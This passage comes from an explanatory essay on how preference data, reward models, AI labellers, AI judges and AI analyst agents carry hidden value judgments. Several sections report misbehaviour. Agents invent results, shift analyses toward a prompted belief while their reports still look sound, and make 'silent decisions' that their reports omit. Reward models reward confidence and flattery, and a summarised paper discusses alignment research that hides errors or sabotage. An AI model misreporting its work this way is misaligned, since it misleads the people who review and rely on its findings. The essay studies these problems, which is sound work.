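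Comparisons also avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently. Suppose Ana would give response A a 6 and response B a 7, while Ben would give them a 3 and a 4. If Ana rates only A and Ben rates only B, A will win by 6 to 4, even though both prefer B. The people in Bansal and colleagues' experiment gave a perfect 7 to a large share of responses, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave it to fewer than 5%, so mixing their ratings could easily cause this mistake. Comparing the responses directly prevents it, and so does having the same person rate both.

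A uniform format also lets developers combine datasets. Cui and colleagues trained their main reward model on 749,702 pairs from four sources, some with scores and some with only rankings. A small difference in score may mean different things in different sources. According to *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024), small gaps between GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback reflect real differences in quality, but small gaps in SHP, a dataset based on people's votes, may not. Cui and colleagues kept an SHP pair only if one response's score was more than twice the other's. That rule removes many pairs whose winner was accidental, but also some that reflect real preferences.

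Pairs can cost more to collect than ratings. Five responses need five ratings, but comparing every pair takes ten judgments. Bansal and colleagues spent $150 on 24,600 AI ratings and $600 on 46,500 comparisons. The comparisons cost more partly because the researchers ran each one in both orders.

These are good reasons to ask for comparisons and to train on pairs, but much weaker reasons to delete everything else. Anyone who has the ratings can make pairs from them in an afternoon and redo them with different weights, as Argilla did, but no one can recover the ratings from the pairs.

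## What choices turn preference pairs into a reward?

After a team has finished collecting preference pairs, it still has to turn them into numbers, because training needs a score for every response, including those no annotator saw. The usual method is to fit a reward model with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes this as the most common approach in 2026.

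### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that the chance of someone choosing one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Here r is a response's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Developers then train the reward model to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

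loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The penalty is small when the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large when it does the reverse. For a gap of 2, the penalty is 0.13 if the chosen response scores higher and 2.13 if the rejected one does.

Suppose 100 people compare the short and long answers to the question about necklaces, and 55 choose the short one. The loss is smallest when σ(gap) is 0.55, which makes the gap log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The gap is the same whether the 55 barely care and the 45 find the short answer useless, or the 55 find the long answer useless and the 45 barely care. Files rarely contain 100 votes on one pair, but the same thing happens when annotators split 55 to 45 across many similar pairs.

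The next stage of training can turn this slight majority into a large one. Developers usually reward the chatbot for high scores and penalise it for drifting from its earlier behaviour. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the ideal result, in which a score gap multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before this stage, a gap of 0.20 means it will give the short one 55% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 0.1 and 98% when β is 0.05. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. An engineer who adjusts β or the scale of the scores to keep training stable also decides how often the 45 people get the answer they wanted.

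### Ranking by average win rate

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people disagree, training a reward model on preference pairs ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to each response's average win rate against the others. Suppose 51 people rank response A first, B second and C third, while 49 rank B first, C second and A third. B gets the highest reward because its average win rate is 74.5%, compared with 51% for A, even though a majority prefers A to B.

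| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 0.51 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 0.745 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 0.245 |

A beats each rival by 51 to 49, but fitting the formula to these votes gives B the highest score, about 0.71 points above A. The reward model therefore predicts that 67% of people would choose B over A, when only 49% would.

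B is a reasonable winner because it is nobody's last choice, while 49 people like A least. A team might choose B to avoid giving anyone a terrible answer, but it would choose A if it thought the majority should decide. A team that uses the standard loss gets B without considering the question. The result also depends on C, even though nobody ranks it first. Without C, A would win by 51 to 49, so whoever selects the responses for comparison can affect which one wins.

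The theorem assumes that the comparisons sample all possible pairs evenly, but those in real files often don't. Tunstall and colleagues, for instance, always included the top-scoring response in the pairs they made from UltraFeedback. In the example above, A would overtake B only if the file contained about 25 times as many comparisons of A with B as of each of them with C. A smaller imbalance could reverse a closer result.

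Average win rates also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Its users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80 of 100 users don't need the grant and each lose 1 point of usefulness by reading about it, while the other 20 each gain 20 points, the average gain is 3.2 points. But 80 of the 100 users prefer answers without the information, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that include it.

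The researchers also proved that no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons alone. The two rankings do agree when people's disagreements are equally random for every response. The average isn't always a better guide, though, since they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Dropping, reversing and cutting pairs

Before training, a team may remove or change pairs that it considers noise. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot comparisons from Anthropic, with the pairs in a different random order for each model. In about 25% of pairs, the rejected response had the higher average score across the ten, even though the models had trained on the opposite label.

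A reward model trained only on pairs from the lowest fifth did worse than guessing on new pairs, so the team tried reversing those labels. In another version, the team trained the model to treat the doubtful labels as less certain. When the gap was near zero, the two responses were often about equally good. In one such pair, a user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses asked what kind the user had in mind.

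Wang, Zheng and colleagues explicitly assume that human choices are a noisy record of an underlying truth. As a check, they asked GPT-4 to label other pairs from the dataset. It agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. This is good evidence that the method finds unusual labels, but weaker evidence that those labels are wrong, because GPT-4 may share the majority's tastes.

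Suppose 80 annotators like detailed answers and 20 like brief ones. The ten models would mostly learn from the 80, and the pairs labelled by the other 20 would rank lowest. If the team keeps those pairs, detailed answers score about 1.39 points higher. Dropping them makes the annotators look unanimous. Reversing them does too, and it also trains the model to prefer the answers those 20 people rejected.

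Cleaning the pairs can still produce a better chatbot. In evaluations by GPT-4 Turbo, the team's cleaned data clearly improved responses to harmful prompts but helped less with ordinary requests. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) also reports that a reward model trained only on pairs classed as robust did better than one trained on the full set. Reversing a label makes sense when the annotator preferred a response that gives out a singer's home address, but it is harder to defend when the annotator preferred a short answer. A better average result doesn't show how the change affected people who prefer short answers.

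Long texts raise a similar problem. Teams usually limit the length of each example to save memory. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used a limit of 1,024 tokens. Teams that drop longer examples treat long conversations as dispensable, while teams that truncate them treat the endings as dispensable. Suppose two 500-token answers follow a 700-token conversation, and an annotator chose one because it ended with a warning to see a doctor. Truncating each example at 1,024 tokens removes the warning but keeps the label, so the model learns to reward whatever else differs between the two answers.

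### Mixing datasets

Teams often combine pairs from several sources, which treats the question each annotator answered as irrelevant. Annotators chose the more helpful response for half of HH-RLHF and the less harmful one for the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

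| Training pairs | Scored the harmful response above the safe one | Matched people's choice of the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise that nobody specified. A larger share of harmlessness pairs would probably make it safer and less helpful, so the size of each file acts as a weight. To keep more information, the researchers trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each response. Ranking responses by the low end of that range lowered the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in one version, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. The team still had to decide how cautious to be, a choice that also arises with Manski's ranges.

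Meta kept helpfulness and safety more separate in *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a reward model for each. The safety model's training data still included 10% helpfulness pairs.

### Correcting for length

Reward models often give longer responses higher scores regardless of quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists dividing each score by the response's length as one remedy. Suppose a 300-word response scores 6 and a 100-word response scores 1. The long response wins, with 0.02 per word against 0.01. But as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, adding 3 to both scores would fit the preference pairs equally well. The scores would then be 9 and 4, and the short response would win, with 0.04 per word against 0.03. Unless a team decides where zero is before dividing by length, an arbitrary constant can determine which response wins.

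Corrections for a bias toward long answers can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model chose between a wrong answer of about 180 words and a correct one of about 170, then between the same wrong answer and the correct one padded to about 480. An older model picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose makers had chosen training data to discourage wordiness, picked it less often when it was padded, so some short wrong answers beat long correct ones.

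A reward that scores a correct answer below a wrong one because of its length is plainly in error. It is less obvious how two correct answers of different lengths should compare. Fein and colleagues think length alone should not change the score, but a pupil who needs every step might want the longer answer to win.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama chatbot with a reward that subtracted points for every 100 tokens. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and did worse on open-ended trivia questions. Neither side effect occurred without the length penalty. They explain that several features, such as length and confidence, correlate with high scores, so a chatbot that can no longer gain points from one will rely more on another.

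All five reward models in the maths study scored confident wrong answers above hesitant wrong ones. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy at picking them fell by 22.6% on average. This could be one reason AI summaries so often state claims with more certainty than their sources do, although the study didn't test summaries.

Some methods correct for several features at once, so somebody has to choose the features. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe wordiness, tone and flattery as "shortcuts" that win high scores without serving the intended purpose. Scores from an ordinary reward model correlated strongly with length and less strongly with tone and flattery. Their method brought all three correlations close to zero, and the reward model became more accurate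 on two standard tests. However, their training also discourages the model from relying on creativity and helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4o. The penalty is mild, and the model can still reward these features, but someone building a story-writing assistant is unlikely to consider creativity a shortcut.

### Adding helpfulness to safety

Teams that train separate reward models usually have to combine their scores. Suppose response A scores +4 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, while response B scores +1 for both. Adding the scores favours A. But one model's scores may vary far more than the other's, so a team might first divide each score by the standard deviation of that model's scores, a measure of their spread. If the standard deviations are 4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, B has the higher total.

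Dividing each score by its standard deviation makes a point of safety count four times as much as a point of helpfulness here, though it looks neutral because it puts both scores on the same scale. The standard deviations also depend on which prompts the team used to calculate them. If the team adds dangerous prompts, the safety scores may spread out and their standard deviation may rise to 3. Each point of safety then counts for less and A wins again, even though the team could easily have added those prompts because it cared more about safety.

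In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out that a deeper problem with adding scores is that an excellent score on one property can make up for a bad score on another. In one of their examples, the first response has a 90% chance of beating a reference response on each of two properties, and the second has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Both responses have the same total raw score.

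The researchers instead estimate the probability that a response is better than the reference on every property. If the judgments are independent, this is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, for the first response and 0.45 × 0.99, or about 45%, for the second. In their experiments, chatbots trained this way were more often both helpful and harmless than those trained on weighted sums. The chatbots were small and old, and other AI models judged them.

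The method still needs a reference response for each property, and the choice of reference acts as a hidden weight. Here are five ways to combine the scores of A and B:

| Method | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the raw scores | 3 | 2 | A |
| Divide by standard deviations of 4 and 1, then add | 0 | 1.25 | B |
| Divide by standard deviations of 4 and 3, then add | 0.67 | 0.58 | A |
| Probability of being good on both, with both references at 0 | 0.26 | 0.53 | B |
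| The same, with the helpfulness reference at 3 | 0.20 | 0.09 | A |

Choosing a row is a value judgment, just like choosing the weights for helpfulness and honesty when converting ratings to pairs.

Meta's developers used either the safety score or the helpfulness score for each response instead of adding the two. In *Llama 2*, they used the safety score if they had tagged the prompt as likely to produce an unsafe response, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise they used the helpfulness score. On an untagged prompt, helpfulness therefore determined the whole score of a response with a safety score of 0.16 but didn't count at all for one with 0.14. Meta published this threshold, so outsiders can see where safety took priority, even if they disagree with the choice. A standard deviation in a training script has a similar effect and is much easier to overlook.

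### What the finished models favour

Researchers can also look for values in a finished reward model by having it score answers to a simple question. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" "Love" scored highest in one model and "freedom" in another from the same developer. The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the second gave many of its lowest to fragments of computer code.

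The researchers compared the models' rankings of more than 7,000 topics with votes by visitors to a website. "Black people" ranked around 203rd in the votes but 6,591st on average in the models. That gap is too large to be explained by the oddness of a group's name as an answer, or by the voters being volunteers who don't represent the public. A search for short, low-scoring answers in one model also found "Jews" among the lowest-scoring answers to questions about both the greatest and the worst thing ever, which suggests that the model penalises mentions of the group whatever the question.

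Christian, Kirk and colleagues suspect that groups' names appear too often in rejected responses, perhaps because many examples meant to teach harmlessness are about hate speech. Poor documentation of the training data makes this hard to check. Few developers would defend the result, so it looks like an error. Scoring "freedom" above "love" is more like a value judgment, though perhaps not a deliberate one.

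Some of that difference comes from the language model that developers start from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". The original language models differed in the same way. To rule out other causes, the researchers built reward models from both language models using identical preference pairs and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant.

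With more data, the difference between Llama and Gemma shrank and was small by about 100,000 pairs, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. A gap also remained between two existing models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although their developer used a method that may preserve more of the original model. These tests used one-word answers, so they don't show how much the difference would affect a long reply about, for example, whether to move abroad for a job. But a team that chooses its base model for speed or price may also be choosing which considerations get more weight.

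### Can developers just test the final model?

Some of these choices are unavoidable, since the pairs don't determine where zero is, and no formula can combine two scores without weighing them somehow. A developer might add that the choices hardly matter if people like the finished chatbot. Testing the chatbot is better than testing the reward model alone, because two reward models that rank every response in the same order can still produce different chatbots if their scores are on different scales.

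But a test can reveal only the problems it measures. In the experiment with the length penalty, the chatbot's score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same while its answers to open questions got worse. Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score calculated from a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or went too far, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. Testers can distinguish these outcomes if they examine what the newly trained chatbot writes and measure other features besides the one they corrected. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind.

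A test by popular vote can also repeat the original problem. If 80 of 100 testers don't need a Pell Grant, the chatbot that never mentions it could win 80 to 20, and the team would conclude that its reward model was working well.

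## Do the judgments disappear when AI systems do the work?

AI models already do much of the work described so far. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and other models scored summaries and compared finished chatbots. Models also clean data, analyse it and write up the results, and they have begun doing parts of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. A model doesn't get tired or support a political party, so a developer might hope to remove the value judgments from a task by giving it to a model.

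When a model does the labeling, a prompt replaces the annotation manual. When the annotators in Sofia were in doubt, their company asked the client. A model that must answer "hate speech" or "not hate speech" gives one of those answers even where the prompt is unclear, and its choice then depends on its training. The developer also chooses the model, the layout and the temperature, often by keeping the defaults. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label data for social science. Of the 85 that recommended it, 48 did not address checking the model's labels.

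### Twelve ways to label the same tweets

Reiter and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They gave seven models the 3,000 tweets that people had labelled on five screens, with the same definitions of offensive language and hate speech. The models labelled the two categories in separate requests, or in one request with either category first. They received tweets one at a time or in groups of six, and some prompts also asked for a confidence score. An engineer could defend any of the 12 resulting designs. Sending six tweets at once, for example, cuts the cost by about 76%. The researchers ran every model on every design three times.

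Repeated runs of the same design had a median agreement of 0.91 on the kappa scale. Changing the design but keeping the model lowered it to 0.76. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. In the table below, the agreement figures are averages over both categories.

| Model | Agreement when repeated | Agreement across designs | Labelled hate speech |
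|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 32% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 33% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 36% |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 40% |

Llama 4 was the most consistent model and GPT-5.4 was nearly as consistent, but Llama 4 labeled about twice as many tweets as hate speech. Repeating a prompt shows only whether a model draws the line in the same place each time, so a company that got almost the same labels on every run could easily think the model was applying the definition neutrally. On a forum with 10,000 comments like these tweets, the company would remove about 4,000 with Llama 4 and 1,900 with GPT-5.4.

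Reiter and colleagues call this variation instrument uncertainty. It comes from choosing one defensible design or model over another, and the usual margin of error doesn't include it. For hate speech, a researcher using one model and one design would report a margin of about 1.7 percentage points, which reflects only chance in which tweets were sampled. Including the choice of design and model raises the margin to 17.7 points. Labelling more tweets would shrink the first margin but hardly change the second.

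People's labels also depended on the design, but less than the models' did. None of the human versions included a question about confidence, so the fairest comparison uses only the six AI designs that also left it out. Across those designs, the models' results varied 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. These ratios are rough because the human and AI designs were not identical. Testing a layout on people first wouldn't have helped much, because asking about both categories together lowered people's rate of offensive labels by 6 points but raised the models' rate by almost 3.

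Confidence scores did not reliably warn that a label would change under another design. Mistral Large 3 gave an average confidence of 84% for its hate speech labels, yet 38% of the tweets changed label under at least one other design. Asking for confidence also changed the labels, and sending tweets in groups of six lowered the scores. In pairs of one tweet whose hate speech label changed and one whose label didn't, GPT-5.4 was less confident about the first about 93% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B about 68% of the time. So low confidence can help a team find doubtful tweets, but it doesn't show which way another design would change their labels. If a design changes most of them in the same direction, the total can change a lot.

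People send tweets in groups of six to save money, so the shift this causes is a side effect and doesn't reflect a view about hate speech. Choosing between a model that flags 19% of tweets and one that flags 40% does involve a value judgment, because the definition mentions hatred and humiliation without saying how much contempt is enough, and people who agree about what a tweet says can still disagree about that. The experiment covered only two categories, both highly subjective, and did not vary the wording of the definitions or include a Claude or Gemini model. The effect may be much smaller for a task such as finding dates in a contract.

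### From labels to conclusions

Researchers often use labels to test a hypothesis, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues examined how often AI labels changed the answer. They collected 37 labelling tasks, had 18 models produce 13 million labels using several prompts for each task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the human and the model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels created a statistically significant difference, removed one or reversed its direction.

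The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, barely better than the roughly 53% for random labels. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o, the best model overall, produced false positives for 26% of the hypotheses without a real difference. When there was a real difference, it missed the difference 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time.

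Accurate labels don't prevent this, because a few one-sided errors can create a false difference between groups. Suppose 30% of 1,000 Conservative sentences and 30% of 1,000 Labour sentences are right-wing. A model labels 70 neutral Conservative sentences as right-wing and makes no other mistakes. It is 96.5% accurate, but its labels show a statistically significant gap of 37% to 30%. Baumann and colleagues also found no significant link between how well people agreed on a task and how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions, so a team can't justify automating a task by showing that people agree on it.

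Somebody who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. That rate reflects the number of attempts more than the models. Each task had at least 90 combinations, and if each combination had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one false positive would be almost certain.

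Choosing a remedy means weighing two kinds of error, as in Rudner's argument. Using 100 human labels and no AI labels brought false alarms down to about 10%, but such a small sample misses many real differences. Statistical corrections that combine human and AI labels also reduced false alarms, but they raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. A researcher announcing a new discovery might accept that increase, but one checking a drug for a rare side effect might not.

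Baumann and colleagues discarded texts on which the annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as correct. Most of the wrong conclusions therefore probably came from the models' labeling errors, not from different interpretations of the categories. The models are also old now, and better ones may make fewer of these errors.

### AI judges

Developers also use models to judge other models' answers. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, general-purpose models rated summaries of public opinion for how well they represented a person's view, how informative and neutral they were, and how suitable they were for making policy. Each model saw the opinion the human rater had written and followed the same guidelines as the rater. The correlation between these models' ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A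 small model that the researchers trained on human ratings reached about 0.48.

Some of this gap is unavoidable, because only one person rated each item and two people with the same opinion might rate a summary differently. But a council that used a general-purpose judge to choose a summariser would rely on preferences that only loosely match those of its residents.

AI judges may also share a preference for AI writing. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine models choose between human-written and AI-written summaries of about the same length, and counted a choice only if it stayed the same when they reversed the order. The models rarely chose the human summary, and most preferred the AI summary more strongly when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one. The experiment doesn't show that the human summaries were better. All nine models were small,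 so stronger judges may not have this preference.

### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Analysing data involves many more choices, including which records to drop and what to adjust for. In a 2018 study, 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they did, and nine did not. Several groups have now repeated this kind of study with AI agents.

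Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran agents based on four models 4,946 times on three datasets, including the one about referees. They fixed the quantity that the agents had to estimate, but the agents still reached opposite conclusions. Telling the agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Other prompts encouraged them to search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected about a third of all runs for faults such as invented results. Excluding those runs reduced the effect of the prompts but did not remove it.

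Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a larger effect from a stated belief in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave agents a short paragraph for or against a position, such as the view that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The two sides began with nearly identical results, but their results diverged over the rounds. When two agents found the same negative association, the one with the anti-immigration prompt treated it as evidence, while the one with the pro-immigration prompt attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. The final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views on immigration.

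Miao and colleagues found that 86% of the agents' reports passed an AI review for major errors. Human reviewers with advanced statistical training checked 40 of them, and a majority of reviewers passed 31 of those, although the reviewers agreed only weakly with each other. Reading a finished report would therefore seldom have revealed the effect of the prompt. The agents' long search may explain why belief mattered more here than in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, but neither study tested this.

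Agents also reach different results when nobody gives them a belief. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that results varied even between runs with identical settings, though it covers only one task and one dataset. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 agents analysed ten years of trading in a large American share fund. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6% a year, and those that counted shares found that it fell by about 5%. Both findings are correct. A broker who earns a percentage of each trade would care about the dollars, while an exchange that charges per share would care about the number of shares.

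The measure an agent used depended largely on its model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet model chose one method and all of those running on its Opus model chose another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 OpenAI agents, 34 measured volume by counting shares. A team that used only those agents would have seen near-perfect agreement and had little reason to suspect that another measure gave the opposite answer.

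Letting the agents review each other's work left the spread almost unchanged. Showing them the five top-rated reports made them agree much more on several questions, but apparently because they copied the reports. On the question about volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

### Judgment calls in alignment research

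*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers what could happen if AI agents take over more and more alignment research. It sets sabotage aside and argues that the agents could unintentionally produce convincing but badly mistaken evidence that a new model is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, to fuzzy, where experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus even if they can't define "bus" precisely. The researchers are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a test of a model's honesty implies about its behaviour after release.

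They expect people to make the largest judgments at first, while agents do tasks that "appear crisp" but contain many smaller judgment calls. One example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. An agent told to report the failure rate has to choose which behaviours to look for, build situations that might provoke them, and interpret the responses, even though the instruction sounds clear. If 200 tests produce 6 clear failures and 14 doubtful ones, the failure rate is 3% or 10%, depending on whether the agent counts the doubtful cases as failures.

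Combining many such results creates another problem, because copies of a model share the same weights and training data and may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they would all miss the flaw if the assumption were false. Then the chance that all ten miss it is at least one in twenty. Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated. They also expect its errors to be harder to spot, because training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers don't notice.

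This is an argument about future systems, and the paper does not measure how correlated agents' errors are. The study of share trading gives the argument some indirect support. All 150 agents chose the same basic method of estimating a trend, while 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions used a method that none of the agents tried. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this difference.

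A mistaken judgment is different from a value judgment. Whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals is a question of fact, so an agent that gets it wrong has made an error, even if the error is hard to find. Deciding how small the risk must be before a company releases the model is a value judgment, because it depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with a delay. Deciding what to test is also partly a value judgment. An agent that tests only for flattery may report the results accurately and still leave out what a reviewer most wanted to know.

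The agent may have misread the 14 doubtful tests, which would be a mistake, or applied a lenient idea of failure to them, which would be a value judgment. A reviewer who sees only "3%" can't tell which happened, and won't know that any tests were doubtful.

### What AI might do better

People also make undocumented choices. AI could improve on human work by applying a written standard uniformly, keeping a record of its reasons, and making it easier to repeat a task under many designs.

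The evidence for uniformity is fairly good as long as the design stays fixed. Six of the seven models that labelled tweets had an average agreement of at least 0.79 with their own earlier labels, and four were above 0.9. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators with detailed guidelines agreed with each other at 0.78. The comparison is rough, because the tweets were different and one figure measures a model's consistency with itself while the other measures agreement among twenty people working separately. Still, one model can label a whole forum, which no single person could do, so users would be more likely to get equal treatment. It is less clear that the model would apply the written standard. The models' median agreement with the majority of human annotators was only 0.54, although the majority may not have followed the definitions perfectly either.

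Records of what an agent did are also useful. Miao and colleagues could see agents with opposing beliefs diverge because they had logged every statistical model the agents tried, including those left out of the reports. Human researchers rarely keep such a record. Agents' written reasons deserve less trust. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) use the term "silent decision" for a choice that appears in an agent's code but not in its report, and they found measurable gaps between code and reports. Stated reasons can mislead too. In the study by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposing beliefs treated the same result differently, and each gave a sensible explanation.

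The evidence is strongest that AI systems can repeat a task at low cost. Labelling the 3,000 tweets three times under each of four designs cost about $2 in total with GPT-4o-mini and $33 with GPT-5.4. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human study the agents imitated took about 27 person-years. Gao and Xiao also had agents rerun the analyses in ten published papers under many reasonable combinations of choices (a multiverse analysis), for a median of $56 per paper.

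Reruns show only the effects of the options that a person or model included. They also make it cheaper to search for a convenient answer. In the immigration experiment, one run cost about $1.68, so $100 would pay for about 60 analyses. A researcher could publish all of them to show how much the answer varies, but could also dishonestly publish only the most convenient one.

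## What does dataset documentation reveal, and what does it leave out?

Developers could make their choices easier to check by describing them when they release a dataset or a model. Researchers have designed several forms for this. The best known is Datasheets for Datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna, 2021) describes it as a long list of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected, preprocessed and labelled it, and how others can obtain and use it.

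Other forms of documentation have a narrower purpose. Data Statements, by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, is for language datasets. It covers the speakers and the annotators, including the annotators' native language and any training in linguistics, so a reader could learn whether the people who labelled tweets in African American English spoke it. CrowdWorkSheets covers how a team designed a crowdworking task and chose the annotators. Google's Data Cards summarise a dataset for readers with different jobs and levels of expertise.

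Scheuerman and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that, of the forms then available, only Data Statements gave clear guidance on stating the values behind a dataset. A team can describe its cleaning without disclosing a value judgment. Suppose a team has cleaned an archive of 100,000 forum comments. It could write:

"We removed low-quality text."

Or it could write:

"We scored each comment for rudeness with a public classifier and removed the 20,000 that scored above 0.3. A threshold of 0.6 would have removed 8,000. Our head of data chose 0.3 because the model is for schoolchildren."

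Both answers are true, but only the second shows that "low-quality" meant rude. It gives the standard, the threshold, a rejected alternative and the person who decided. Someone building a model for adults can see that 12,000 comments were removed for a reason that doesn't apply to their model.

Dataset documentation rarely describes other ways the data could have been sampled, cleaned or labelled. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the web pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories, against a list drawn largely from *Datasheets for Datasets*. Thirty-nine pages described how people had sampled, cleaned or labelled the data, but only two described alternatives. They first published these results in 2023. They looked only at the pages where people download the data, so some of the missing details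 may be in research papers.

Some developers publish exact thresholds. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model trained partly on web pages that came with scores for educational quality. The team kept the pages that scored at least 3, about 25% of them. Anyone who thinks this is too strict can try a threshold of 2. Otherwise the team relied mostly on filters that other developers had applied to their own collections, so readers have to look for those standards in other documents.

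### Who labelled the data?

Records of labelling have similar gaps. In *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) randomly sampled 200 machine learning papers from 2013 to 2018, in fields from medicine to the humanities. Forty-five of those papers appeared to involve collecting new labels from people.

| Detail | Papers that didn't report it |
|---|---|
| Who labelled the data | 19 of 45 (42%) |
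| What instructions they had | 22 of 45 (49%) |
| Whether several people labelled the same item | 31 of 45 (69%) |
| How the labellers trained for the task | 38 of 45 (84%) |

A reader who doesn't know whether several people labelled each item can't tell if a label is one person's opinion or a majority's. Six papers reported that several people had labelled every item, and only three of those included a measure of how well the labellers agreed.

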